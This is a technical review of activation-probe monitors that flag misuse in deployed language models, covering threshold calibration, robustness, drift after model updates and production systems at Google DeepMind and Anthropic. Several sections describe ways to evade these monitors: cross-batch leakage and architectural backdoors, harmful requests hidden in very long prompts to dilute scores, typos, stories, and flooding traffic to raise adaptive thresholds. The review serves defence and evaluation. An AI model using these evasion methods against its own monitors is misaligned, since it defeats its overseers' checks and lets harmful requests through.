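A quantization scale that covers the whole batch also lets information pass between users. Foerster and colleagues tested this on three small language models with 1 million to 135 million parameters, and recovered 99.6% to 100% of another user's tokens in the runs that finished within four hours. Each batch held only two sequences, and the attacker saw one number per step, the log-probability of the model's top choice. Real services are noisier, and when the researchers sent the same prompt to a commercial service 20 times, the log-probability varied. They didn't test whether a hostile input could change a classification.

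An attacker who can alter the model file before deployment has far more power. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that small changes to a model's structure let one user read or replace the answers of others in the batch. The changes could also push another user's activations in a chosen direction, which, with the best settings, made three small language models refuse nearly every request.

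Their defence is a program that traces which users' inputs can affect each output. It examined 1,680 publicly available model files and proved that 361 kept users separate. In another 269, it found unintended leaks, all from quantization scales shared across the batch. It reached neither result for the rest. The program can't yet handle every operation, or models whose array sizes depend on the input, and each proof covers only one set of input sizes. Where it works, a developer could include the probe in the model file so that the program checks the monitor's score as well as the model's answer.

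### Hostile requests and activation monitors

A monitor can inherit these weaknesses from the model even if the monitor's own statistics are frozen. If it normalizes with live batch statistics, it can also add a weakness of its own.

The success rates above don't estimate how often attacks on such a monitor would succeed. Someone hiding a harmful request is in some ways better placed than the attackers in the image experiments, because the target is their own request. But they usually can't see the monitor's score or choose which requests share a batch, and on a busy service they may supply only a small part of each batch. Text is also harder to adjust finely than an image, because an attacker must replace whole tokens rather than make tiny changes to pixels. A verdict flips only if the score moves by more than its margin, which none of these experiments measured.

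A limited search found no direct test of an activation monitor with a hostile request in the same batch. Khatri's Undercurrent gives each request its own copy of the probe so that one request's stored data can't leak into another's. Khatri tested the software with a second request running at the same time, but that request wasn't hostile, and Khatri describes the probes' resistance to attack as unknown.

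Undercurrent also lets an operator limit how long a request waits for its probe, and choose whether the request continues or stops when time runs out. Since these probes share a pool of workers, heavy use by others could delay a probe past the limit. If the operator has chosen to let requests continue, a harmful one could then go unchecked. Khatri recommends stopping the request when unchecked output would be worse than a cut-off answer, although an overload can then interrupt harmless requests too.

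For a direct test, researchers would score the same harmful and harmless requests in batches with ordinary inputs and then in batches with hostile ones, and count how many verdicts change. Using batch-invariant kernels would prevent rounding differences from causing any of those changes. The researchers would also have to record which requests actually shared a batch.

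## Audits of alarm thresholds fixed on validation data

Even if no other request can affect a monitor's score, the verdict still depends on a threshold that developers chose earlier using other data. Audits have found that badly placed thresholds cause much larger errors than those Khatri found from rounding. In some of these audits, the monitor still ranked harmful inputs above harmless ones almost as well as it had in validation.

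### From harmless scores to a threshold

Developers usually set a threshold by running the monitor on harmless validation examples and choosing a score that an acceptable share of them exceed. With 1,000 harmless examples and a limit of 1% false positives, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, which has ten scores above it. Developers need harmful examples only to measure how many the monitor catches at that threshold.

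The threshold therefore depends on the few harmless examples with the highest scores, whereas AUROC counts every harmful–harmless pair equally. Suppose a monitor scores 100 harmless prompts and 10 harmful ones. Six of the harmless prompts score above all the harmful ones, and the other 94 score below them. The AUROC is 0.94, but any threshold low enough to catch a harmful prompt also flags those six harmless ones. If the monitor may flag at most 5% of harmless prompts, it catches none of the harmful ones.

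The threshold also depends on which harmless examples the developers drew. In a little more than half of all samples of 1,000, setting the threshold at the eleventh-highest score gives a true false-positive rate above 1%. To be confident of meeting the limit, developers have to set the threshold higher than that score.

### Why a 5% limit needs 59 harmless cases

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, an audit from October 2026, Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud used a standard statistical method to choose thresholds that meet a limit on false alarms with 95% confidence. The most cautious threshold a sample can provide is the highest score among its harmless examples, so the smallest usable sample is one just large enough for that threshold to meet the limit with 95% confidence.

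If the threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless cases, the true false-positive rate exceeds 5% only when all m cases fall outside the top 5% of harmless scores. Each case has a 95% chance of doing so, so the probability that all m do is 0.95^m. This is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. Developers therefore need at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify a 5% limit with 95% confidence.

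For a limit α, the requirement is

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

which gives 29 cases for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

Developers with more harmless cases can use a lower threshold, though not as low as simple counting would allow. With 100 harmless cases and a 5% limit on the false-positive rate, simple counting would set the threshold at the sixth-highest score, but 95% confidence of meeting the limit requires the second-highest. That threshold gives an average false-positive rate of only 2%, so the developers miss some harmful cases they could otherwise have caught in return for that confidence.

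The method works for any distribution of scores, but it assumes that the cases are independent and that harmless traffic in deployment comes from the same distribution as those cases. It does not guarantee detection, so even a monitor with random scores could pass.

### Several readings of one task

A monitor may score an agent many times during a task, and a single alarm may be enough to interrupt the task. If each reading of a harmless task has a 5% chance of raising an alarm and the readings are independent, a monitor that interrupts at the first alarm will interrupt 40.1% of harmless tasks with ten readings (1 − 0.95^10) and 64.2% of those with 20. To keep the rate per task at 5% over ten independent readings, developers would have to reduce the rate per reading to about 0.5%.

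Readings of the same task are rarely independent. The false alarm rate per task stays at 5% if the readings always agree, but reaches 50% if no task gets more than one alarm. The rate per reading is therefore not enough to work out how many harmless tasks the monitor will interrupt.

Gao avoids the problem by treating each task as one case, scoring it by its highest reading, and setting the threshold from those scores. This leaves less calibration data, because 1,000 readings from 20 tasks count as only 20 cases.

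### Four tests of fixed thresholds

Gao applied this method to four prediction problems. One used McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations. In another, monitors predicted, before Llama-3.2-3B had written anything, whether it would refuse a request. The other two involved agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use software tools, the monitors predicted whether the agent would follow instructions planted in a tool's output. In ST-WebAgentBench, the agent operated customer-management software through a browser, and the monitors predicted whether it would fail its task.

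For each problem, Gao compared monitors that used the visible text, the activations or both. Gao fixed the monitors' thresholds on calibration data for limits of 5% and 10%, then tested them on separate data. No monitor met the goal of catching at least 80% of positive cases at both limits.

| Problem and monitor | AUROC | False positives, 5% limit | Detection, 5% limit | False positives, 10% limit | Detection, 10% limit |
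|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
| High-stakes, text and activations | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals, text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
| Refusals, text and activations | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, last-token activations | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
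| AgentDojo, text and last-token activations | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, average activations | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |

Adding activations to the text monitor raised detection at the 5% limit by 26 percentage points for high-stakes conversations and 11 for refusals. At the 10% limit the gains were 8 and 4 points, and the gain for high-stakes conversations could be due to chance. Some of the refusal requests in the test set had also appeared in the training set. On the 762 that had not, the gain at the 5% limit was still 8 points.

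These two problems fell short of the 80% goal for different reasons. For high-stakes conversations, Gao had only 69 harmless calibration cases, so the threshold for the 5% limit had to be their highest score. That threshold produced under 1% false positives on the test data, which suggests that a larger calibration sample would have allowed a lower threshold and more detections. For refusals, Gao had 372 harmless cases. Even an ordinary threshold without the 95% confidence requirement caught only 74.8% at the 5% limit, so the shortfall came mainly from overlap between the two groups' scores.

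Gao also trained a refusal monitor to do well at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC was lower than that of the ordinary activation monitor (0.918 against 0.934), but at the 10% limit it caught more refusals (81.1% against 77.8%) with fewer false alarms. A developer choosing by AUROC would have picked the worse monitor for that limit. The result is only suggestive, because Gao had already seen the test results, and a version for the 5% limit reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

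### Errors in both directions on AgentDojo

In AgentDojo, each case consisted of up to ten attempts by the agent at the same task. The attempts differed because the model's outputs were partly random. Of 82 test cases, 38 included at least one attempt in which the agent carried out the planted instructions, and 75 included at least one in which it did not. Many cases were in both groups.

The monitor that averaged activations over the whole request ranked single attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.922. But its threshold for the 5% limit was above every score in the test, so it caught none of the 38 positive cases and raised no false alarms. At the 10% limit it caught four.

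The other monitors had the opposite problem at the 10% limit. For the monitor that read the last token, the threshold was the fifth-highest score among 100 harmless calibration cases, which should have kept the false-positive rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. It flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The two sets contained different user tasks, which was apparently enough to invalidate the certificate.

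The test had only 38 positive cases, just under the minimum of 40 that Gao had set, and catching none of them is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The results also depend heavily on treating ten attempts as one case, so a system that lets its agent retry needs a different threshold from one that doesn't. When Gao later used only the first attempt in each case, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 positive cases at the 5% limit instead of 2 of 38.

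The overall false-positive rate can also be low when the rate for some users is high. At the 5% limit, the text monitor's false-positive rate was 2.7% overall, but both of its false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14.3%.

On ST-WebAgentBench, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao couldn't set a threshold. The test set had 2,237 readings, but they came from variations on a small number of task templates, and Gao counted each template as one independent case. The calibration set had only 23 harmless templates, and even a 10% limit on the false-positive rate requires 29. Without a threshold, the monitor raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention because a false-positive rate of 0% would look like a success.

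The four problems show that a threshold can fail in several ways even when the monitor's AUROC is good. They aren't enough to estimate how common such failures are, because Gao didn't choose the problems at random and both agent tests used one layer of one small model.

### Typing errors and unfamiliar text

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested how typing errors, which a human reader would hardly notice, affect a probe for malicious prompts, such as requests for dangerous help and attempts to override an agent's instructions. They work for Zenity, a security company that deploys probes of this basic design, according to Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*.

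David and colleagues trained a probe on messages from 29 datasets, reading the last token of the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B. They then altered test messages with up to five everyday slips, such as hitting a neighbouring key or ending a question with a full stop, which changed an average of 3.3 characters per message. At a false-positive rate of 1%, detection fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.9925. The share of harmful–harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order nearly quadrupled, from 0.2% to 0.75%, but remained small. A threshold set for 1% false positives lies among the highest-scoring harmless messages, where a few harmful messages with reduced scores make a large difference.

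Moving the threshold could not have prevented this loss, because David and colleagues had already reset it for the altered messages so that the false-positive rate was 1% in both tests. An operator who kept the old threshold would probably have seen more false alarms as well, because the scores of harmless messages rose slightly on average.

The cause was that the probe used only one token, and several of the edits were close to it, near the end of the message. A single typing error rotated the activation vector at the token where it occurred by 43 to 56 degrees, more than the typical 35 degrees between the final activations of two unrelated prompts. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of the effect remained.

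Probes that used the whole message lost at most half a percentage point on the same edits. But when David and colleagues put an error in every second word, a probe that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the last-token probe. Probes that could weight tokens unequally lost about 4 points. The best way to combine tokens therefore depends on where the errors are.

The researchers also tried to repair the last-token probe. Training it on messages with errors raised detection on the altered messages to 93.8%. A better method, which raised detection to 98.7%, added a fixed 30-token text after the user's message and trained the probe to read the end of that text, far from the errors. The server then discards the extra text, so it doesn't affect the answer.

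Unfamiliar sources of text caused much larger losses than typing errors. David and colleagues repeatedly left one dataset out of training and tested the probe on it. On the seven datasets with both harmful and harmless messages, average detection at 1% false positives was 38.9%, even though the researchers reset the threshold for each dataset and added no typing errors. Reading the activations after the fixed text raised average detection to 47.2%.

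One of the datasets contained only harmless conversations with agents that use tools. When it was left out of training, all five probe designs falsely flagged more than 97% of its examples at a fixed threshold of 0.5. An operator who attached such a probe to a new product could get false alarms at this rate on the first day, without any change in the model or the server.

### What a few labelled examples can fix

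One way to handle unfamiliar text is to train the probe on examples of it. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on synthetic conversations, then on labelled examples from the target datasets, half of them high-stakes. In a post about the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 of these examples raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 examples, it rose above 0.97, and the probe outperformed a 70-billion-parameter language model prompted to do the same task.

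These are improvements in ranking. Only 16 of the 32 examples are harmless, which is too few to certify even a 10% limit on the false-positive rate. The developers also can't reuse the training examples to set the threshold, because a probe tends to score its training examples more accurately than new ones. They need a second set of harmless examples from the new source, and for a low false-positive rate it has to be larger than the set that improved the probe.

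The synthetic training also left the probe's scores too low. McKenzie and colleagues found that the probe consistently underestimated the stakes compared with the labels. A developer who assumed that a score of 0.5 meant an even chance of high stakes would therefore set the threshold too high.

### Frozen probes after a model update

A threshold can also fail because developers change the model. In the earlier example from Shire and Kim, updates left AUROC almost unchanged but raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 15%. Duan's June 2026 tests, mentioned earlier, covered a wider range of updates, which often lowered AUROC too. It fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 1% to 3% after quantization.

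The 2,520 cases covered probes for four purposes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, with different layers and training samples. Duan fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model's weights. Fine-tuning damaged probes most when Duan had quantized the model first. About one in seven fine-tuned cases had an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable, but no case did after quantization alone.

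The likely reason is that quantization is meant to preserve the model's calculations, while fine-tuning deliberately changes them. The probes failed in nearly the same cases whether the operator kept the add-on separate or merged it into the model's weights.

The effect also depended on what the probe was looking for. The table covers all the updates, including quantization.

| What the probe detects | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection at 1% false positives | Median change in detection at 5% false positives |
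|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% of cases | −0.089 | −6.7 points | −13.8 points |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | −0.024 | −10.0 points | −8.7 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | −0.014 | −11.7 points | −6.9 points |
| Unsafe prompts among similar safe ones | 7.9% | −0.005 | −3.3 points | −1.7 points |

For high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but detection at 1% false positives fell by almost 12 percentage points. A developer who re-tested this probe and looked only at AUROC might have left it in service. The figures at 1% are uncertain because each test set had at most about 150 harmless examples, and the threshold depended on one or two of them. The comparison also holds the false-positive rate at 1%, so it excludes any extra false alarms that an unchanged threshold might produce.

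Fine-tuning a model on a behaviour doesn't always break the probe for that behaviour. Safety training, which included refusals, left the probe for unsafe prompts comparatively stable, but training on removing personal information did the most damage to the probe for personal information.

### Repairing a probe without labels

In Duan's tests, retraining a probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, but retraining requires labels, unlike realigning the activations.

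The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of the model, then fits a transformation that brings the new activation vector for each prompt as close as possible to the old one. During deployment, the monitor applies this transformation to each activation from the new model before passing it to the old probe. The same transformation works for every probe that reads that layer.

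Duan tried this repair on 216 combinations of model, update, probe and layer, and it worked in all 111 that needed it. For harmful requests, the repaired probes had an AUROC of 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update. For personal information, the range was 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855. Performance became much worse when Duan shuffled the pairs so that the old and new vectors came from different prompts.

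Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70, which is a fairly lenient standard. Duan did not test whether the old alarm threshold still gave the intended false-positive rate. After such a repair, developers would still have to run harmless examples through the new system and reset the threshold. They also need to keep a copy of the old model, or at least its activations on a stored set of prompts.

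The developers can freeze the transformation once they have fitted it. The repair then uses the same numbers for every request, so it doesn't make one user's score depend on another's prompt.

### Recalibration on live traffic

An operator could try to prevent stale thresholds by continually recalculating them from recent requests. For example, the monitor could flag any request that scores higher than 99% of the last 10,000. A model update that raised every score by the same amount would then have no lasting effect, because the threshold would rise as well.

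But whether a request is flagged would again depend on what other people had sent. As with batch statistics, the rule can't distinguish a model update from a rise in harmful requests, and it flags about 1% of traffic in either case. If 5% of requests become harmful and they have the highest scores, the monitor catches only about a fifth of them. If no requests are harmful, it still flags about 1% of them. Someone could also raise the threshold by sending many blatantly harmful requests from disposable accounts, so that a subtler request gets through.

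A more cautious operator could keep the threshold fixed and use recent scores only to detect that something has changed. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested such a detector on classifiers that read text. The detector uses only the classifiers' scores, so an operator could also attach it to an activation monitor.

The detector compares a window of recent scores with a frozen reference sample. It calculates the share of scores below each possible value in both sets and finds the largest difference between the two shares. If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the largest difference is at least 0.3. The detector raises an alarm when this difference exceeds the maximum recorded on nearly every harmless test stream.

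The detector eventually raised an alarm in all 800 tests with an artificial change in the input. In 86.8% of them, it raised no alarm before the change and none on a matching stream without a change. The tests were fairly easy because the inputs switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones.

When Leong mixed harmless general prompts, conversations, code and creative writing, the detector's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Leong had already removed prompts that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing, so the effect on unfiltered traffic might be larger. Recalibrating the detector on a representative sample of the mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. Leong ran this experiment on only one classifier and describes the results as exploratory.

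The shift detector's alarm threshold had therefore failed in the same way as the thresholds it was supposed to check. For long deployments, Leong recommends a reference sample that is continually updated with recent traffic. This should reduce alarms about gradual harmless changes, but a gradual increase in harmful requests would also become part of the reference.

### What conformal guarantees assume

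Conformal prediction methods provide a formal guarantee without assuming any particular distribution of scores. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among 19 harmless examples. If the next harmless request is exchangeable with them, meaning that every ordering of the 20 is equally likely, it has at most a one-in-20 chance of scoring above all 19, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

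This requires only 19 examples instead of 59 because its guarantee is weaker and holds on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. If the examples are independent, the probability that the developer's particular sample gives a true false-positive rate above 5% is 0.95^19, or 38%. Gao's method reduces that probability to 5%, but it needs independent cases from a single distribution, not just exchangeable ones.

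Both guarantees apply to harmless traffic as a whole, so they allow a much higher false-alarm rate for one group of users if the rate is lower for others. Conformal methods assume that new requests are exchangeable with the calibration examples, so the guarantees also no longer apply when the traffic changes after calibration, for example because of typing errors or a new product.

Statisticians can extend the guarantee to some changes by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. The correct weight for an example is how common that input is now divided by how common it was during calibration. The method assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same.

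Leong tried to estimate these weights for four safety classifiers from their internal representations of calibration examples and new traffic. For three of them, the estimation procedure could separate the two groups perfectly, so it treated every calibration example as unlike the new traffic and gave them all the same minimum weight. As a result, the method had almost no effect. On a collection of jailbreak prompts, the method's label sets for the classifier Llama Guard included the correct label only 55.5% of the time, against a target of 90%. Compressing the representations to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised this to 88.5%.

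That repair is an experimental result without a guarantee, because all of Leong's calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so more had changed than the method allows for. The weights also come from recent inputs, so the verdicts of a monitor that used them would again depend on other people's requests.

It is simpler to freeze the threshold and occasionally reset it using a new sample of traffic that people have checked and found harmless. Other users' requests then can't move the threshold between resets. The sample should include many customers and tasks, since hundreds of similar requests from one program don't count as independent cases. For a 1% limit, it needs at least 299 cases.

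The 95% confidence applies to each reset separately. If an operator resets the threshold every month from an independent sample of the minimum size, the probability that all 12 thresholds meet the limit could be as low as 0.95^12, or 54%. To be 95% confident that all 12 do, the operator would need about 540 harmless cases each month.

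## What developers report from monitors in service

The audits above used public benchmarks and mostly small models. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which develop the Gemini and Claude models, have published detailed accounts of activation monitors for their own products.

Google DeepMind's monitor is meant to stop people from using Gemini for cyberattacks. This is difficult because a request for help with an attack can look much like one from someone defending a computer system. Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe the probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The probes use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, taken from the prompt but not the answer. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all single short prompts.

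### Short attacks in very long prompts

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so a user can paste in several codebases. To test the probes on such prompts, Kramár and colleagues hid short harmful requests at the start or end of a large amount of code, or just before its last part. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in long prompts. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 10% and 88%.

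If s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n tokens, the two probes compute

averaging probe: (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n

attention probe: (a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ) / (a₁ + … + aₙ)

The probe computes a second score for each token and applies a softmax to these scores to get the weights a. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that score 10 each, all other tokens score −1, and the alarm threshold is 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the unweighted average is 1.2, so a probe that uses it raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe doesn't raise an alarm.

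With attention, the same problem appears in longer prompts. If each harmful token has 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, the request has 96% of the total weight in the short prompt but 0.2% in the long one, where the score is −0.98. Kramár and colleagues describe the softmax as "overtriggering" on long inputs, but in their results the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks. The dilution comes from the user's own input, so it would happen even in a batch of one.

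One solution is to use the highest token score instead of an average. The harmful request then scores 10 however long the prompt is, but a longer prompt has more chances to contain a harmless token with an unusually high score. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of such a score, 0.05% of 500-token prompts and 59% of 900,000-token prompts will contain at least one. One of the probes that used maximums caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

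The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. If the weights are equal, one token that scores 5 among nine that score −1 gives an average of −0.4 and no alarm, while ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 10 give an average of 10.

The table compares several probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google DeepMind prompted to act as a classifier. The first two columns of figures show false alarms and the others show missed attacks. For the last column, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks as stories.

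| Monitor | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
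| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected design | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The selected design handled long prompts almost as well as training on them, which cost 22 times as much. It helped much less with the other shifts and still missed more than 40% of the rewritten attacks.

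The probe with the highest moving average did well on missed attacks but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. That figure is imprecise because the test probably contained only 61 conversations, as all its rates are multiples of 1/61. The comparison may also be unfair to linear probes. Kramár and colleagues had tuned their training procedure for larger probes, and on other datasets their linear probe did much worse than linear classifiers from earlier work.

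### Choosing the thresholds for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold by minimizing a weighted sum of errors on short validation prompts. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5, so one more percentage point of false alarms was acceptable only if it reduced missed attacks by at least ten points. None of the validation prompts were long, and the ordinary ones were not about coding, whereas all the ordinary prompts in the test set were. The error rates above therefore measure the thresholds on unfamiliar inputs, which is more informative than a test on data like the validation set.

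The weights strongly affect the selected design's error rates. In an earlier version, where missed attacks had a weight of 1, the selected design flagged only 0.2% of ordinary short prompts but missed 17% of short attacks and 10% of long ones.

They also combined the probe with a language model. Prompts that score below a lower threshold are treated as harmless, those above an upper threshold are treated as harmful, and the rest go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The best version sent about 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text, or about 3% according to an appendix. The exact advantage is uncertain because the error bars overlap and the researchers plotted the results by trying different thresholds on the test data.

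Google DeepMind used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini, but the published error rates come from offline tests, not from a live server. The researchers generated activations on Google's AI processors, saved them to disk, and later ran the probes on ordinary processors. Some of the harmless test prompts were real user traffic with personal information removed, which makes the false-alarm rates more realistic.

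### From averages to streaming at Anthropic

Anthropic had encountered dilution earlier. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared ways to detect prompts about biological weapons using activations that the model had already computed. A probe that averaged over the prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested. They got better results from the moving average in the table above, which updates after each token:

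new average = 0.5 × token's score + 0.5 × old average

The probe uses the highest value the average reaches. If token scores run from 0 to 1, one isolated 1 among zeros gives 0.5, while three in a row give 0.875, regardless of prompt length. This probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that needed 2% of the main model's computation. Retraining a copy of the model's last layer worked better but took more computation than a probe.

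The researchers compared the methods at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% because they considered ordinary AUROC unreliable at the low rates that matter in service. None of these detectors was in service, and nobody had yet tried to attack them directly.

The production system followed in January 2026. As Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe it, a linear probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model is writing its answer. The aim is to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is

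0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives 3, the classifier gives −3 and the final threshold is 0. The final score is 0.3, so the system refuses. If something lowers the probe's score by 1, the final score falls by 0.55 to −0.25 and the system no longer refuses. Combining the scores roughly halves the effect of any error in the probe, as long as the exchange still reaches the second stage.

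McKenzie and colleagues' two-stage design used the group's median score to decide whether a sample went to the second stage. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use fixed thresholds instead, so combining monitors this way adds no dependence on other requests.

In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, Cunningham and colleagues got the best results from a probe that read every layer. They trained it on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens but used a moving average in operation, because that requires storing only one number between tokens. They also used the moving average in their tests, so the results reflect this change. They cut off the test conversations at 20,000 tokens, far short of the prompts on which the Gemini probes failed. A moving average doesn't dilute a harmful passage, but longer conversations give more chances for a false alarm.

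### Refusal rates on real traffic

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic tested the system in a "shadow deployment", scoring production traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

These are the most useful published figures for an activation monitor on real traffic rather than benchmark requests. They show how much compute the second stage uses. They also imply that if nearly all requests are harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, even if every alarm was false.

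Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for the first-generation system, which used separate classifiers and no probes. This comparison overstates the improvement. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured the 0.38% as an increase in refusals, equal to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older system on production traffic, it refused 0.073%.

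| System | Refusals on production traffic | Computation relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage classifier without a probe | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe followed by probe and classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The system with the probe refused slightly more often than the two systems above it, so its main advantage was cost. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1% of the cost of running the model. (The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a refusal rate of 0.036%, which matches the version without a probe.)

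The table also allows a rare check of how well thresholds transfer from a test dataset to live traffic. For the first two systems, the researchers had set the thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On Anthropic's traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, and the second was less than half of it. The two systems protected different Claude models, whose users may have sent different requests.

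### Monitors and safeguards since February 2026

Anthropic has since extended its probes to detect cyberattacks. With Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it introduced probes that measure the model's activations as it generates text, according to Fortune (2026). Cyber Security News reports that there are six.

Developers also change their safeguards after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a similar trade-off for cyberattacks. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests. These classifiers caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more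 likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

It is unclear how much these classifiers use activations, or whether Anthropic adjusted thresholds, retrained the classifiers or changed what they are supposed to block. Whatever it changed, error rates measured at launch may no longer apply to the safeguards in use a few months later.

Monitors built on sparse autoencoders have also been used commercially. Goodfire built probes for the Japanese company Rakuten that read latents to find personal information in text. The latents come from a smaller model that runs alongside the main one, so the scores depend on the smaller model's serving configuration, not the main model's. Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's production data and trained the probes entirely on synthetic examples. Any threshold based on those examples would have to work on real text the developers had never seen.

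Activation monitors may become more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey gave this as a reason for Anthropic to improve, evaluate and deploy the monitors more urgently.

### Attacks that nobody flagged

A refusal rate doesn't show how many harmful requests a monitor missed. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful and the monitor flags 500. Those 500 could include all of the harmful requests or none. Reviewers can check the 500 flagged requests, but to find the harmful ones the monitor missed, they would have to search the other 999,500.

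Anthropic partly addressed this by paying people to attack the system. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, defined as a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for the two-stage system without a probe, but with only one discovery the difference could easily be chance. The test shows that a determined attacker needed considerable effort, but the attackers' requests were not a sample of real misuse.

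Developers can also compare two detectors on the same traffic. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 write a short safety assessment after each of its answers. The self-assessment isn't an activation probe, although it reuses computations the model has stored. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones among them.

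These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so anything that classifier misses doesn't count against either detector. From June 2026, for example, self-assessment uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

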